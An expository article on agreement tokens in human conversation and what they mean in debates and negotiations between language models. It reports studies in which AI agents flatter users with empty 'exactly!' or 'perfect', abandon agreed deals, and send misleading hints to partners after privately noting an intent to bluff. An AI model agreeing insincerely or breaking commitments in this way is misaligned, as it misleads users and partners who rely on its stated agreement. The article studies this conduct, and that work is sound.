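# Agreement Tokens and Early Consensus in Discussions Between Language Models

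## Acknowledgement and agreement in human talk, and how model debates work

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A vote usually decides the final answer. Researchers designed the procedure hoping that the models, which they call agents, would catch each other's mistakes. Often the agents agree within a round or two and then stop challenging each other, and their messages contain many phrases like "exactly", "you're right" and "good point". These phrases are hard to interpret because an agent that writes "good point" may then adopt the other agent's answer or just repeat its own.

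People use such phrases just as loosely, and conversation analysts have spent half a century working out how. They study recorded talk to determine what each turn does, given what came just before it. The sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson founded the field in the 1960s and early 1970s. Analysts transcribe telephone calls, family dinners and medical visits, including breaths, overlaps and silences measured in tenths of a second. Their main evidence for what a turn did is how the next speaker treated it.

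An acknowledgement token is a short response such as "mm hm" or "yeah" that shows receipt of what someone said without necessarily agreeing with it. An agreement token is a word or phrase such as "exactly" or "you're right" that displays agreement. (Engineers also use "token" for the unit of text that a language model processes; "model token" is the clearer name for that.)

### "Uh huh", "yeah", "oh" and "wow"

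When a speaker reaches the end of a sentence, others have a chance to start talking. Anything longer than a sentence, such as a story or a chain of argument, therefore requires listeners to pass up that chance repeatedly. Schegloff's *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982) describes "uh huh" as one way of doing so. Tokens used this way are called continuers. By declining a turn, the listener treats the speaker as still in the middle of something.

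Linguists before Schegloff had mostly read "uh huh" as a signal of attention or understanding. Schegloff objected that a listener who says it at best claims to be paying attention and does not prove it. Looking at the speaker or giving almost any other reply would also show attention, so attention cannot explain why someone says "uh huh" in particular. A listener who says "uh huh" passes up a turn and also a chance to start a repair, which is the field's term for dealing with a problem of speaking, hearing or understanding. Listeners can start a repair by saying "huh?" or "who?"

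One explanation of why people hear agreement in "uh huh" is that listeners often ask for a repair ("what?") before they disagree. A listener who says "uh huh" passes up the chance to ask, and so seems to have no trouble with what the speaker said and not to be about to disagree. This inference is weak because it rests on something the listener did not do, and the same listener can still object two sentences later. Schegloff wrote that the token is equivocal as a sign of agreement, "as participants who have relied on it will have discovered and regretted". In one of the recordings, a speaker reports that a man is going to make "his own paintings", and the listener replies "mm hmm". The speaker then corrects "paintings" to "frames", so the listener had acknowledged a mistake.

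Short acknowledgements also differ in who tends to speak next. *When Phonation Matters* summarises a 1984 analysis in which Jefferson associated "mm hm" and "uh huh" with "passive recipiency", meaning that the listener keeps listening. "Yeah" tends to come from someone who is about to speak, and what they then say can be an objection as easily as a compliment.

Jefferson (2002), in *Is "no" an acknowledgment token?*, took up a colleague's proposal that Dutch speakers say "no" after a negative statement simply to acknowledge it. Jefferson at first felt that this could not be right, because "no" in that position seemed to mean "I'm with you", whereas "yeah" meant only "I understand what you said". She was thinking of a telephone call in which Maggie, who had briefly blacked out at a wedding reception, tells a co-worker that her mother asked whether she had drunk too much, and that she said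 no. The co-worker takes Maggie's side with a long, emphatic "No".

Jefferson then counted how often people said "no" after a negative statement. In ordinary conversation, British people did so 86% of the time (193 cases) and Americans 27% (248 cases). British doctors talking to patients did so in 37% of 63 cases, and American doctors in none of 68. She noted that the doctors' samples were small and badly matched. She concluded that British speakers use "no" merely to acknowledge what was said, while Americans outside medicine, and British doctors at work, reserve it for taking someone's side. Different populations therefore use the same word differently, and a researcher who counts words from a fixed list of "agreement words" will miscount agreement in at least one of them. I see no reason to expect this to be easier with language models, since each has its own verbal habits.

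John Heritage called "oh" a change-of-state token. As Whitehead (2011) explains in *Some Uses of Head Nods in "Third Position" in Talk-in-Interaction*, a speaker uses it to register that the last utterance changed what he or she knows, and so treats that utterance as news. In one of the recordings, a woman asks why a friend's father is going to Norway for the holidays. When she hears that his parents live in Oslo, she nods slowly and says "Oh". Her response shows that she has learned something, but doesn't show whether she thinks the trip is a good idea.

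Assessments, such as "wow" or "beautiful", evaluate. Goodwin argued in *Between and Within Alternative Sequential Treatments of Continuers and Assessments* (1986) that an "oh wow" goes beyond a continuer because it responds to the particulars of what the speaker said. It can also close a story, whereas a listener who says "uh huh" treats what came before as leading up to something more. According to Novick and Sutton's summary of this work in *Acknowledgment Acts in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (1994), continuers tend to overlap the speaker's next words, while speakers typically wait for an assessment to finish before continuing. "Good point" has the form of an assessment, but the person saying it may be evaluating only one premise of an argument whose conclusion they reject.

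### Going along with a story and siding with its teller

A listener can help a story along without taking the teller's side. Stivers (2008), in *Stance, Alignment, and Affiliation During Storytelling*, distinguishes alignment from affiliation. Alignment in this sense, which is unrelated to AI alignment, means going along with the activity under way, for example by letting a story continue. Affiliation means supporting the other speaker's stance, such as by treating an event as funny, outrageous or sad because the teller does.

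Stivers studied about 40 stories that Americans told face to face on video, with 40 nods that came without any accompanying word. Spoken continuers such as "mm hm" only aligned with the telling. Stivers argues that a nod also claims access to the teller's stance, as if to convey "I can see how that was for you". Nods clustered just after the teller had given the listener access to the experience by quoting what someone said or adding a vivid detail. Tellers noticed the difference between nods and spoken continuers. In one story, a hair stylist planning a birthday dinner for her boyfriend mentions that she has a gift certificate for the restaurant, and her colleague says "mm hm". The stylist adds "for my birthday", which doesn't advance the story, and looks up. She continues the story only after her colleague nods.

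A nod in the middle of a story counts as early support, but it is much weaker than accepting a claim. When a patient explains why she fears a lump is cancer, she takes her doctor's nods as a sign that the doctor accepts how she came to be worried, not as confirmation that the lump is cancer.

A nod is not an adequate response at the end of a story, because the listener is then expected to take a stance and a nod does not convey one. In one example, a man tells a friend how he and another boy used to ride skateboards down the steepest hills in ridiculous helmets, and the friend only nods. The tellers add more detail about the helmets, get nothing further, and one gives up with "And you could give a damn". Assessments, by contrast, can come too early. When one young woman says partway through a plot summary that the play "sounds so good", her friend says "wait" and carries on. Stivers found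 only two nods at the end of a story, so the claim that they are inadequate there rests partly on their rarity.

The same thing happens to continuers such as "mm hm." A caller to a radio show describes a judge who grew sick of contracts that take things away in small print, and the host says "mm hm" after each sentence. The caller means to end with the judge declaring the contract void, but the host says "mm hm" again, and the caller has to explain that this could help a woman who had phoned in earlier. The earlier tokens had helped the story along, as Schegloff observes, but the last one showed that the host had missed the point. A "yes" after a question is an answer, and so a full turn in its own right.

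### The preference for agreement

People also tend to agree quickly and plainly but to delay, soften or preface their disagreement, a pattern called the preference for agreement. The term describes how people build their turns, not what they want, so someone who badly wants to refuse an invitation will still usually do so indirectly. Sacks described the pattern in the early 1970s, and Anita Pomerantz developed it.

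Two replies from one telephone call have become the standard illustration of how people accept and decline invitations. Invited to visit some time, Bea starts saying "I would like to" before the invitation is over. Invited for coffee that same morning, she breathes out, says "Well that's awfully sweet of you", doubts that she can make it, and explains about an advertisement and having to stay near the phone. A long enough silence can signal refusal or disagreement by itself. In another recording, someone asks "D'they have a good cook there?" and, after 1.7 seconds of silence, adds "Nothing special?" The other person replies "No", which agrees with the revised question.

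Speakers also preface disagreement with a token agreement, as in "yes, but", so counting only the "yes" would misclassify the response as agreement.

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) measured the timing of 195 responses to requests, offers, invitations, proposals and suggestions in old telephone recordings. It counted 123 acceptances and 72 refusals, treating a response as a refusal only if no part of it accepted. The most common gap before the first word was about a quarter of a second for both. The two differed only at around 700 milliseconds, with a quarter of the refusals starting later than that, against 9% of the acceptances. A long silence therefore suggests a refusal, though most refusals come without one.

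Wording was a better indicator of the answer. "Well" opened 29% of the refusals and 5% of the acceptances, and a response beginning with "well" had a 78% chance of being a refusal. Timing was more closely related to the wording than to the decision. Hedged acceptances ("Yes, as far as I know") most often came after about half a second. The few flat refusals tended to come earliest, often before the other person had finished. This suggests that delay goes with careful, qualified responses, whether they accept or refuse.

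I would not apply the numbers to arguments about facts, because these people were deciding whether to come to dinner, not defending an opinion. But the finding that listeners use delay as evidence does carry over. In an experiment that Kendrick and Torreira describe, people heard a speaker agree to a favour after a gap of 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds, and rated the speaker as less willing the longer the gap was. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* (Kendrick, 2015) gives the usual gap between turns as about 100 to 300 milliseconds.

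### Grounding

Psychologists also studied these small words, but they asked how two people come to know that one has understood the other. Grounding is the process by which speakers establish that something has been understood well enough for present purposes. Most later work builds on the account that Clark and Schaefer (1989) gave in *Contributing to Discourse* and tested against a large collection of secretly recorded British conversations.

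In their model, a speaker presents an utterance and the partner accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The utterance joins the pair's common ground, meaning what each takes the other to take for granted, only when both believe that the partner has understood it well enough for their current purposes. In one example, a man asks how much Norman "gets off", meaning time off work. The other man says "pardon", the first repeats the question, and the second replies "oh, only Friday and Monday", which is evidence that he has understood. A reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have exposed a misunderstanding, and the two would have needed several more turns to sort it out.

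Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. continuing to pay attention;
2. starting on a relevant next contribution;
3. acknowledging, with a nod or "uh huh";
4. demonstrating the understanding, for instance by paraphrase;
5. repeating the speaker's words verbatim.

How much evidence of understanding a speaker needs depends on the stakes and the difficulty. In one exchange, a man reads out a book's identification number, "F six two", and his listener repeats it in full. The first man says "yes", and the listener thanks him. Each piece of evidence is weaker than the one before it, which is why people do not keep acknowledging each other's acknowledgements indefinitely.

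When people lose one way of showing that they have received a message, they use words for it more often, and in written exchanges words are the only way. In the same British recordings, people who had asked a question followed the answer with something like "m" 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone, where nobody can see a nod. Novick and Sutton studied telephone calls in which a person playing the part of a computer gave driving directions, and found 1,107 acknowledgements in 2,499 turns. In one call, the guide gave a long instruction, heard nothing, and had to ask "Okay?" before going on.

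Everything on that list is evidence that the listener understands, but not that they agree. A barrister can paraphrase the other side's case accurately and then argue against it. How far language models give this kind of evidence, if they do, is a separate empirical question.

### How a debate between models runs

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the usual form of model debate in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. An ordinary program runs the debate and passes messages between the models.

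1. *Blind answers.* Each agent receives the question and writes an answer with its reasoning, without seeing any other agent's.
2. *Exchange.* The program copies each agent's message into the other agents' prompts.
3. *Revision.* Each agent, with its own earlier answer still in view, reads the others' messages and writes an updated answer. The exchange and the revision repeat for a set number of rounds, or until all the answers match.
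4. *Vote.* The program picks out the final answers and returns the most common one.

Du and colleagues tested debates on arithmetic, school mathematics, chess moves and biographical facts, mostly using three copies of one model and two rounds. They found the final answers more accurate than those of a single model. They also noted that the agents were agreeable. When they changed the instructions so that the agents held on to their own answers more stubbornly, the debates lasted longer and ended in better answers. The accuracy figures are out of date because the models of early 2023 were far weaker than today's, but the procedure is still in use.

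To separate what agents say from what they answer, let aᵢ(t) be the answer of agent *i* after round *t*, with aᵢ(0) its blind answer. A flip is any change from one round to the next, aᵢ(t) ≠ aᵢ(t−1), whatever caused it. If three agents' blind answers split two to one and the dissenter flips to join the majority, the debate ends unanimously. The result looks more certain, but it is the same one a vote would have returned without debate. Debate improves on a simple vote only if agents sometimes flip away from a wrong majority or find an answer that none of them started with, and for that at least one agent has to keep disagreeing long enough for the others to reconsider.

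The revision step requires only an updated answer, so anything an agent writes about the others' arguments, including whether it agrees with them, is optional.

### What drops out when models debate in text

Model debates lack most of the signs that people rely on. All the agents write at once, each working from the previous round's messages, so they can't overlap one another or respond to a turn that is still in progress. An agent therefore has no opportunity to use a continuer.

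Gardner (2001) argues in *When Listeners Talk*, a study of "mm" and similar acknowledgement tokens, that listeners learn a speaker's stance from how these tokens sound and where they occur in the talk. Written discussions between language models have no prosody, so "right" could be eager or weary.

Pauses carry no meaning in a debate between models, because the time a model takes depends on the hardware and the length of the text, and the other agents never learn what it was. Delay can still carry meaning in written exchanges between people. *Dispreferred responses when texting* (2015) found that, in 329 text-message exchanges, a reply to a request or invitation was much more likely to be a "no" if it took more than a minute. Texters can see when a message arrived, whereas agents in a debate usually receive the finished text in one batch.

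Agents also cannot stay silent, and this may matter most. *Third turn repair* points out that people notice when continuers such as "mm hm" are missing, even though these are less than full turns. A human listener who doubts an argument can therefore withhold the "mm hm" and let the speaker infer the doubt. In the standard procedure, an agent has to produce a full answer in every round, whether or not it has anything to add. If it asks the others what they meant, it cannot get a reply before its own next answer is due. A misunderstanding that "pardon?" would clear up in two seconds can last the whole debate.

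An acknowledgement between agents usually opens a turn that the agent has to take, and the agent then writes more. Novick and Sutton found that people also open turns with an acknowledgement and go on talking, and observed that such a token can hardly be meant to invite the other person to continue. Text preserves the choice and order of words, including the "yes, but". This is useful because Kendrick and Torreira learned more from the wording of a reply than from its timing. But a model can produce careful wording without social consequences, so its hedges may not track its answers the way a caller's do.

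Some systems depart from the standard format by letting agents speak in turn, as in a group chat, or by letting them pass. This makes the debates a little more like spoken conversation, mainly because agents can stay silent.

### "Good point"

In an invented example, two agents are asked, "How many months have 28 days?" Agent A's blind answer is 12, because every month has at least 28 days and the question is meant to trick people who think only of February. Agent B's blind answer is 1. The program then shows each agent the other's message, and B's next message begins, "Good point, every month does have at least 28 days." This opening alone can be read in at least five ways.

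| Reading of "Good point" | What B has done | How the message might go on |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Registered A's argument | B sets out its own reasoning and gives no verdict on A's |
| Conversational alignment | Gone along with the joint review and let A's line of argument run | B adds a step to A's reasoning or asks A to develop it, without endorsing it |
| Affiliation | Taken A's side about the question being a trap | "It is a sneaky question", with 1 and 12 both still possible |
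| Concession before disagreement | Granted the premise in order to contest the conclusion | "But anyone who asks this means exactly 28, so 1" |
| Changed answer | Flipped from 1 to 12 | "My answer is now 12" |

The readings can overlap, since B might side with A about the trap and also flip. B's opening also paraphrases A's premise, which would be fairly strong evidence of understanding in a person. It is weaker evidence in a model, because A's words are in B's prompt and easy to copy.

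The rest of B's message is the easiest evidence to get. It usually shows whether B only conceded a point or changed its answer, provided that the program makes every agent state its answer in a fixed form in every round and keeps the blind answers for comparison. Without the blind answer, nobody can tell whether an agent switched to 12 or thought so from the start.

Receipt, alignment and affiliation are harder to tell apart, since B could answer 1 under any of them. One test is to give A a bad or irrelevant argument and see whether B still opens with "Good point". If B does so whatever A writes, the phrase is at most a receipt, and possibly a verbal habit. If the phrase appears only when A takes a stance that B also defends in other messages, affiliation is the better reading. The conversation analyst's test is A's next message. If A writes "So we agree on 12" and B replies that it never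 said so, B has shown, like the radio caller, that A misread it. A's reading is evidence about how agents take the phrase, but it cannot settle what B's answer was. The conversation analyst's test also can't be used in the last round, which has no next message.

Suppose B did change its answer to 12. B may have found the argument convincing, or it may have adopted 12 because another agent held it, which is conformity in the everyday sense. B could say "Good point" in either case. Removing A's reasons and showing B only the answer "12" helps to separate the two. B may also give one answer in front of the others and another when alone, and asking it again in private helps to check for this. Solomon Asch's experiments raised the same question about people who gave wrong answers aloud after hearing a group give them.

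Finally, B might have changed its answer anyway, as models often do when someone asks them the same question twice. A no-peer control tests for this by having B answer again without seeing any other agent's answer. If B changes its answer from 1 to 12 in 30 of 100 runs alone, and in 50 of 100 after reading A's message, then A's message accounts for about 20 of those 50 flips, even if more than 20 of them begin with "Good point".

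## How models ground, and agreements they do not keep

An "uh huh" suggests understanding only if the listener would have asked for clarification when something was unclear. Language models seldom ask, so their acknowledgements are weaker evidence of understanding than a person's.

### Models acknowledge more than they ask

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared people with GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, using 300 written conversations from emotional support, English lessons and charity appeals. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, the model generated its own version from the conversation so far. Its turns were 77.5% less likely than the human turns to contain a follow-up question, a clarifying question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions appeared in 28% of human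 turns and 11% of the model's. Clarifying questions appeared in 3% of human turns and none of the model's.

GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but the same study also tested an open model, Mistral, before and after preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that raters like. Follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%, above the human rate of 13%. The margins of error overlap and this is only one pair of models, but the results suggest that preference training can make a model display understanding more often and check it less.

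*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs of people using OpenAI's models. Users asked for clarification three times as often as the models did, and asked follow-up questions about sixteen times as often. The models also produced too many acknowledgements, which gave a false sense of "understanding", according to the study. This seems to contradict the finding about GPT-3.5 because the two studies counted acknowledgements differently. The earlier one counted only turns that did nothing except acknowledge, which chat models rarely produce, while the later one also counted an "I understand" at the start of a longer answer.

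On clarification, the logs are weaker evidence against the models than the headline ratio implies. In a comparison set where a person played the assistant, that person asked for clarification in 2% of turns, the same rate as the models. Users had to correct the assistant more often when it was a model, in 18% of their turns compared with 3% with a person. The requests also differed, which may explain some of the gap. A user's message had a 12% chance of signalling a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation and a 30% chance straight after another such message, though hard requests would produce the same pattern without one failure causing the next.

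For their Rifts benchmark, Shaikh and colleagues chose 1,740 real opening requests and predicted whether each called for a clarifying question, a follow-up or just an answer. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, worse than guessing. They scored 96% on requests that needed only an answer and 2% on the rest. A small model reached 54% when a separate program predicted trouble and prompted it to ask. The models were therefore able to ask questions but didn't by default. How newer models would score is unknown.

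### "Exactly!" in reply to "yes"

Some of a model's agreement comes from the software around it. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) analyses recordings of French speakers using ChatGPT's voice mode. One speaker, Emma, has lost her central vision and wants the agent to read her a newspaper. She has never used a voice agent and responds to it as she would to a person, with "oui", "d'accord", "okay", "tout à fait" and "voilà". The agent breaks off after each of these five tokens, sometimes mid-word. In three cases it then evaluates what she said. It answers her first "yes" with "exactly!", although she has made no claim for it to confirm.

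The likely cause is a rule that treats any speech followed by silence as a finished turn, though OpenAI does not publish the details. A sixth token, a whispered "oui", was apparently too quiet to trigger the rule, and the agent kept talking. After the fifth interruption, Emma twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue. She had learned to withhold response tokens, which human speakers rely on, and gave no more in the remaining minutes.

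In another recording, the agent teaches a beginner, Cédric, a card game. It says that players generally start with ten cards. A friend silently holds up three fingers, and Cédric tells the agent that they would rather play with three. The agent agrees, calls three cards each "perfect" and never mentions the ten. Another friend laughs quietly at this. It was reasonable for the agent to give way, since it had said that players could adjust the number. But it had just recommended ten cards, so "perfect" can hardly be its assessment of three.

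Agents are just as courteous to each other, even when they refuse to change their labels. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two copies of GPT-4o mini label excerpts from lessons, court cases, interviews and medical abstracts. ("Coders" here means text labelers, not programmers.) When the copies disagreed about a label, they debated it for up to three rounds. Like people, they acknowledged the other's view before rejecting it, often following "I understand" with "I still assert". They asked far fewer questions than people do and sometimes repeated an argument almost word for word. The evidence about people comes from earlier publications, not from a matched group. The prompts also drew on advice about constructive discussion, which may account for some of the politeness.

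The two copies' labels matched closely for every category, with an agreement score above 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but their accuracy ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Two copies of one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that a label is right.

Kim and Mitchell also found that longer debates, and debates that ended without agreement, were associated with higher accuracy when the copies later relabelled the data. They suggest that arguing over borderline cases clarifies what a category covers. Yet accuracy was also higher where the copies had correctly resolved fewer conflicts, which is hard to explain if the debates raised accuracy. Another possibility is that when a category is easy, the copies disagree only about its hardest cases and fail to settle them.

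### A game that tests whether agents keep their word

Nothing in a debate about a label obliges an agent to act on what it agreed to. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, built a game in which agreements have consequences. Two agents buy from a common supply of, for example, 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has its own budget and three private projects. A project might turn one stone and five wood into nine points. A round has three steps:

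1. *Talk.* The agents take turns to write up to five messages each. Each agent also writes private notes that the other never sees.
2. *Purchase.* Each agent submits its order separately, and may do so before the talk has run its course.
3. *Outcome.* If the two orders together exceed the supply of any material, the round is overdrawn and both agents score zero. Otherwise each scores the projects it completed. Both then see what the other ordered, but not what the other scored.

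Yao and colleagues paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash with themselves and each other for 720 games of four rounds each. In some games the agents' best plans were compatible, while in the most competitive ones the best joint score was about half of what the two could have earned if neither had to share. They used only scenarios that every model had solved alone with full information, so the difficulty should lie in working together.

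In the most competitive games, pairs that could talk earned 63% of the best possible joint score, compared with 18% for pairs that could not. Across all the games with talk, about half the rounds were optimal, meaning the pair earned the highest possible joint score. About a third were suboptimal, and 15.7% were overdrawn.

To find out what went wrong, Yao and colleagues used language models as judges. The judges read the messages, private notes and orders, and labelled each round. A round could receive several labels.

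| What the judges looked for | All rounds | Optimal | Suboptimal | Overdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement abandonment | 17.1% | 7.4% | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| Conflicting beliefs about the game | 21.4% | 17.1% | 19.8% | 38.8% |
| Retreat to a safer, poorer deal | 32.6% | 11.9% | 66.4% | 32.8% |
| Repair of a misunderstanding | 23.8% | 29.5% | 25.7% | 0.9% |

A round is labeled "agreement abandonment" when an agent says publicly what it will buy or avoid and then orders something materially different without warning, even if its partner never accepted the plan. In one round with this label, an agent wrote in its notes that its partner had lied to it, told the partner that it was "leaning toward" fiber, and ordered mostly silicon. The message was a misleading hint, and calling it a broken agreement is a stretch. Human annotators and the judge agreed fairly well on this label, scoring 0.63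 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but they compared only 40 rounds.

The 17.1% is a share of all rounds, including any in which neither agent committed to anything, so the rate of abandonment among rounds with a commitment must be at least as high. But more than half of the overdrawn rounds involved no abandonment, so abandoned commitments explain only some of them.

### Two deals that fell through

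In one game, agent B proposes to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving A with 8 stone and 2 wood. A accepts and orders that share. B then recalculates, sees that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and orders 2 stone and 10 wood. The orders add up to 12 wood from a supply of 10, and both agents score nothing.

Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia". In its notes at the moment of purchase, B assumes that A took "around 5-8 stone as discussed", so it had kept a vague version of what the deal gave A in stone but lost the limit on its own wood. Yao and colleagues' report that the notes contain no reference to the agreement is therefore not quite right.

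In another game, agent A says that it will take 6 stone and 2 or 3 gold. B repeats these quantities, adds its own 4 stone, checks that the total is 10 and writes "Let's lock this in!" This is excellent grounding by the standards of human conversation, since repeating and paraphrasing were the two strongest kinds of evidence on Clark and Schaefer's list. B submits its order. A then announces that it will take all 10 stone and, in the same message, invites B to use "the remaining stone", although none would be left. B can no longer change its order, so the two orders together exceed the supply.

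B's careful check showed that B had understood the deal, but A broke it. An agent's acceptance is evidence about that agent, and A was still free to give a different order later, whatever either agent had said.

Yao and colleagues ran another 120 games, pairing Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini and showing both agents all the projects from the start. Conflicting beliefs about the game fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but agreement abandonment fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. Ignorance of what the partner needed therefore cannot explain most of the broken commitments.

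Yao and colleagues propose that the models fail to connect the quantities they order to the quantities they promised. They did not test this mechanism, and a simpler possible explanation is that some agents broke their word on purpose. The game's instructions tell each agent to maximise its own reward, and the sample reply includes the private note "I should bluff." But overdrawing hurts the agent that does it as much as its partner, and A's remark about the remaining stone looks more like a mistake than a plan. Asking each agent to restate the deal just before it orders would help to distinguish forgetting from deliberate defection. They list that distinction as future work.

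### Accepting the first offer and keeping a poor deal

Agents sometimes accepted a deal before they could know whether it was good. In 12.9% of rounds, one agent told the other what to take, usually in the first message. In the first round of games with fixed projects, partners followed 20.4% of these proposals exactly. The models differed widely, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepting 44% of such proposals, Qwen 3.5 Flash 32% and GPT-5 mini 21%.

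Yao and colleagues conclude that this deference trapped pairs in poor outcomes more often than not. Their figures support that only for games in which the projects changed every round, where 20.9% of proposals led to exact compliance and a suboptimal result, and 14.4% to exact compliance and an optimal one. In the first rounds of fixed games, the figures were 8.2% suboptimal and 12.2% optimal, so about 60% of the accepted proposals were optimal, slightly better than the average round. An early offer can be a decent guess, but the agent that accepts it has not found out whether it is.

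Poor deals also persisted. When a pair had avoided an overdraw but could have done better, it placed exactly the same orders again in 29.2% of cases. This happened more often when the partners stayed together (40.7%) than when one agent's memory was wiped between rounds (15.9%). Showing both agents all the projects raised the rate from 23.1% to 46.7% in the pairing that Yao and colleagues tested. The agents seem to have settled on a plan early and stopped looking for a better one because they had nothing left to find out about each other.

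Agents also settled easily on even splits. In one round, an agent says that 6 stone, with a little wood, would let it run a project twice for 18 points. Its partner also wants 6 and suggests 5 each as a compromise, and the first agent replies that this sounds reasonable. The judge classed this as a retreat because the agents never worked out which of them could make better use of the sixth stone. Without the scores, the exchange would look like successful cooperation.

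### The same word with two meanings

Agents can also sincerely agree to a plan but understand it differently. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging a program. The engineer agrees and spends the week on PyTorch, a modern software library, but the lead meant its predecessor, also called Torch, which the client still uses. Their conversation would not reveal the misunderstanding, because neither has a reason to hesitate or ask.

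Liu and colleagues had a model read the transcript and write multiple-choice questions about what the participants had decided. Each participant answered alone, and different answers pointed to a possible disagreement. Asking "do you agree?" would not have revealed it, since each would say yes. They tested this after 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. Their specially trained model found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed were genuine and had not come up. Some of these may concern matters that nobody had considered until they had to choose an answer, but they would still be gaps in what the meeting had settled.

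Models are poor at finding such gaps from a transcript alone. On invented two-person dialogues with planted disagreements, the best off-the-shelf model, GPT-5.4, scored 49.5 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed disagreements and useless questions. When it also saw each participant's private goals and assumptions, its score rose to 82. The test's design explains part of the gain, because the disagreements were planted in those assumptions. The gain still shows that the missing evidence lay outside the conversation, so a model could not have found it by paying closer attention to words like "agreed".

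The negotiation game produced a visible version of the Torch problem. The game calls each agent's projects by the same three names, although their contents differ. In one round, an agent insists that "project_c" needs two stone, while its partner insists that it needs five gold and a wood. Each is right about its own project, but they treat the mismatch as a dispute about facts and never resolve it. A person would probably guess that the two had different lists. In another game, an agent asks its partner which set of rules it is using.

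### When agents recover

Agents do sometimes repair a misunderstanding. In one round, B proposes a split based on a wrong idea of what A's project requires. A says that there may be some confusion, gives the correct amounts and suggests a new split. B accepts, both agents order what they agreed, and the round is optimal.

How often repair happens is uncertain. The judge found it in 23.8% of rounds, but this was its least reliable label. In the 40 rounds that people also checked, the judge found repair in 40% and the people in 15%. If the judge overcounted by the same proportion elsewhere, the true rate would be closer to one round in ten. Repair is nearly absent from the overdrawn rounds in the table partly because the definition excludes attempts that did not improve the agents' understanding.

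Agents recovered more dependably from failures that the game reported. After an overdraw, pairs repeated the same orders only 0.6% of the time and earned points in 83.3% of the following rounds. But after a suboptimal deal, agents see a positive score and have no direct sign that they could have earned more.

Instructions had mixed effects. In 20 competitive games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, telling the agents to start by sharing their project details cut overdrawn rounds from 28.7% to 17.5% and raised optimal rounds from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling them to reason about their partner's goals instead lowered the optimal share to 16.3%. These figures are rough because there were so few games, but they suggest that sharing project details helps more than reasoning about a partner's goals.

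Liu and colleagues' questions also helped teams of models. They tested small Qwen models on HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which each agent holds only part of the information the group needs. Ordinary discussion solved 24.6% of the tasks. Asking the agents to reconsider whether any disagreement remained raised this to 26.2%, or one more task. Questions from the specially trained model, followed by more discussion wherever the answers differed, raised it to 35.4%, or seven more tasks than ordinary discussion.

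The extra discussion does not explain the gain. Questions from an untrained model prompted further discussion just as often and for nearly as many rounds, but with them the agents solved only two more tasks than in ordinary discussion. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents gained 7.6 percentage points from the trained model's questions, so the benefit was not limited to weak models. The agents could make use of a disagreement after a well-chosen question exposed it, but they gained little from being asked whether they disagreed.

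## Friendly and hostile committees: stated agreement and changed answers

The agents in the negotiation game could break a deal because their orders did not have to match what they had said. Stated agreement constrains an agent's opinion even less, since the agent can write "I agree" turn after turn and keep its original answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) recorded both what language models said about agreeing and what they answered.

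Small committees of models discussed 50 survey questions about politics and social values, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. None has a correct answer, so the study can show whether members changed their minds but not whether they should have. Qian used three kinds of committee:

- *Same model:* three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra.
- *Same family:* GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol.
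- *Mixed:* GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

Each committee debated both as a group of three and in separate pairs. Every member first answered alone, picking one of the survey's options and writing a paragraph of reasons. The members then replied to each other for four turns in pairs or five in threes. Each friendly or hostile turn came with an instruction that the other members never saw. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground and concede readily. The hostile instruction was to attack every position, including the member's own, and not to agree just to be agreeable. Neutral turns had no added instruction.

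At each turn a member wrote a reply, a label for how far it agreed with the message it was answering, its current option and its current reasons. Only the reply went to the others. Qian took five measurements from these debates:

1. *Reported agreement.* The member's own label, on a scale of strong agreement, mild agreement, mild disagreement and strong disagreement. (Qian calls the mild levels "leaning".)
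2. *Agreement in the text.* A model from another developer, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated the reply on the same scale without seeing the label or the tone instruction.
3. *Change per turn.* Qian compared the member's option with the one it held at its previous turn, and Gemini judged whether its written conclusion had changed.
4. *Change in probabilities.* For Qwen and Inkling, Qian could read how probable the model made each option, and how fully it endorsed its own earlier reasons.
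5. *First against last answer.* Qian compared what a member answered alone with what it answered at its last turn.

The label refers to the other member's message, not to the survey question. In the debate about university education, Inkling and Terra both began by completely disagreeing that university matters more for boys. Under a hostile instruction, Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. It still labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it supported Inkling's conclusion. Inkling conceded the point about rights and labelled its reply "leaning agree". It kept its original answer, so the two agreed on the survey question throughout, even though the transcript reads like an argument.

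### Tone changes what members say

Across the six settings, members reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. The rate was 64.7–92.4% in neutral turns, so the models agreed by default, and friendly instructions raised the rate by only about 4 to 11 percentage points.

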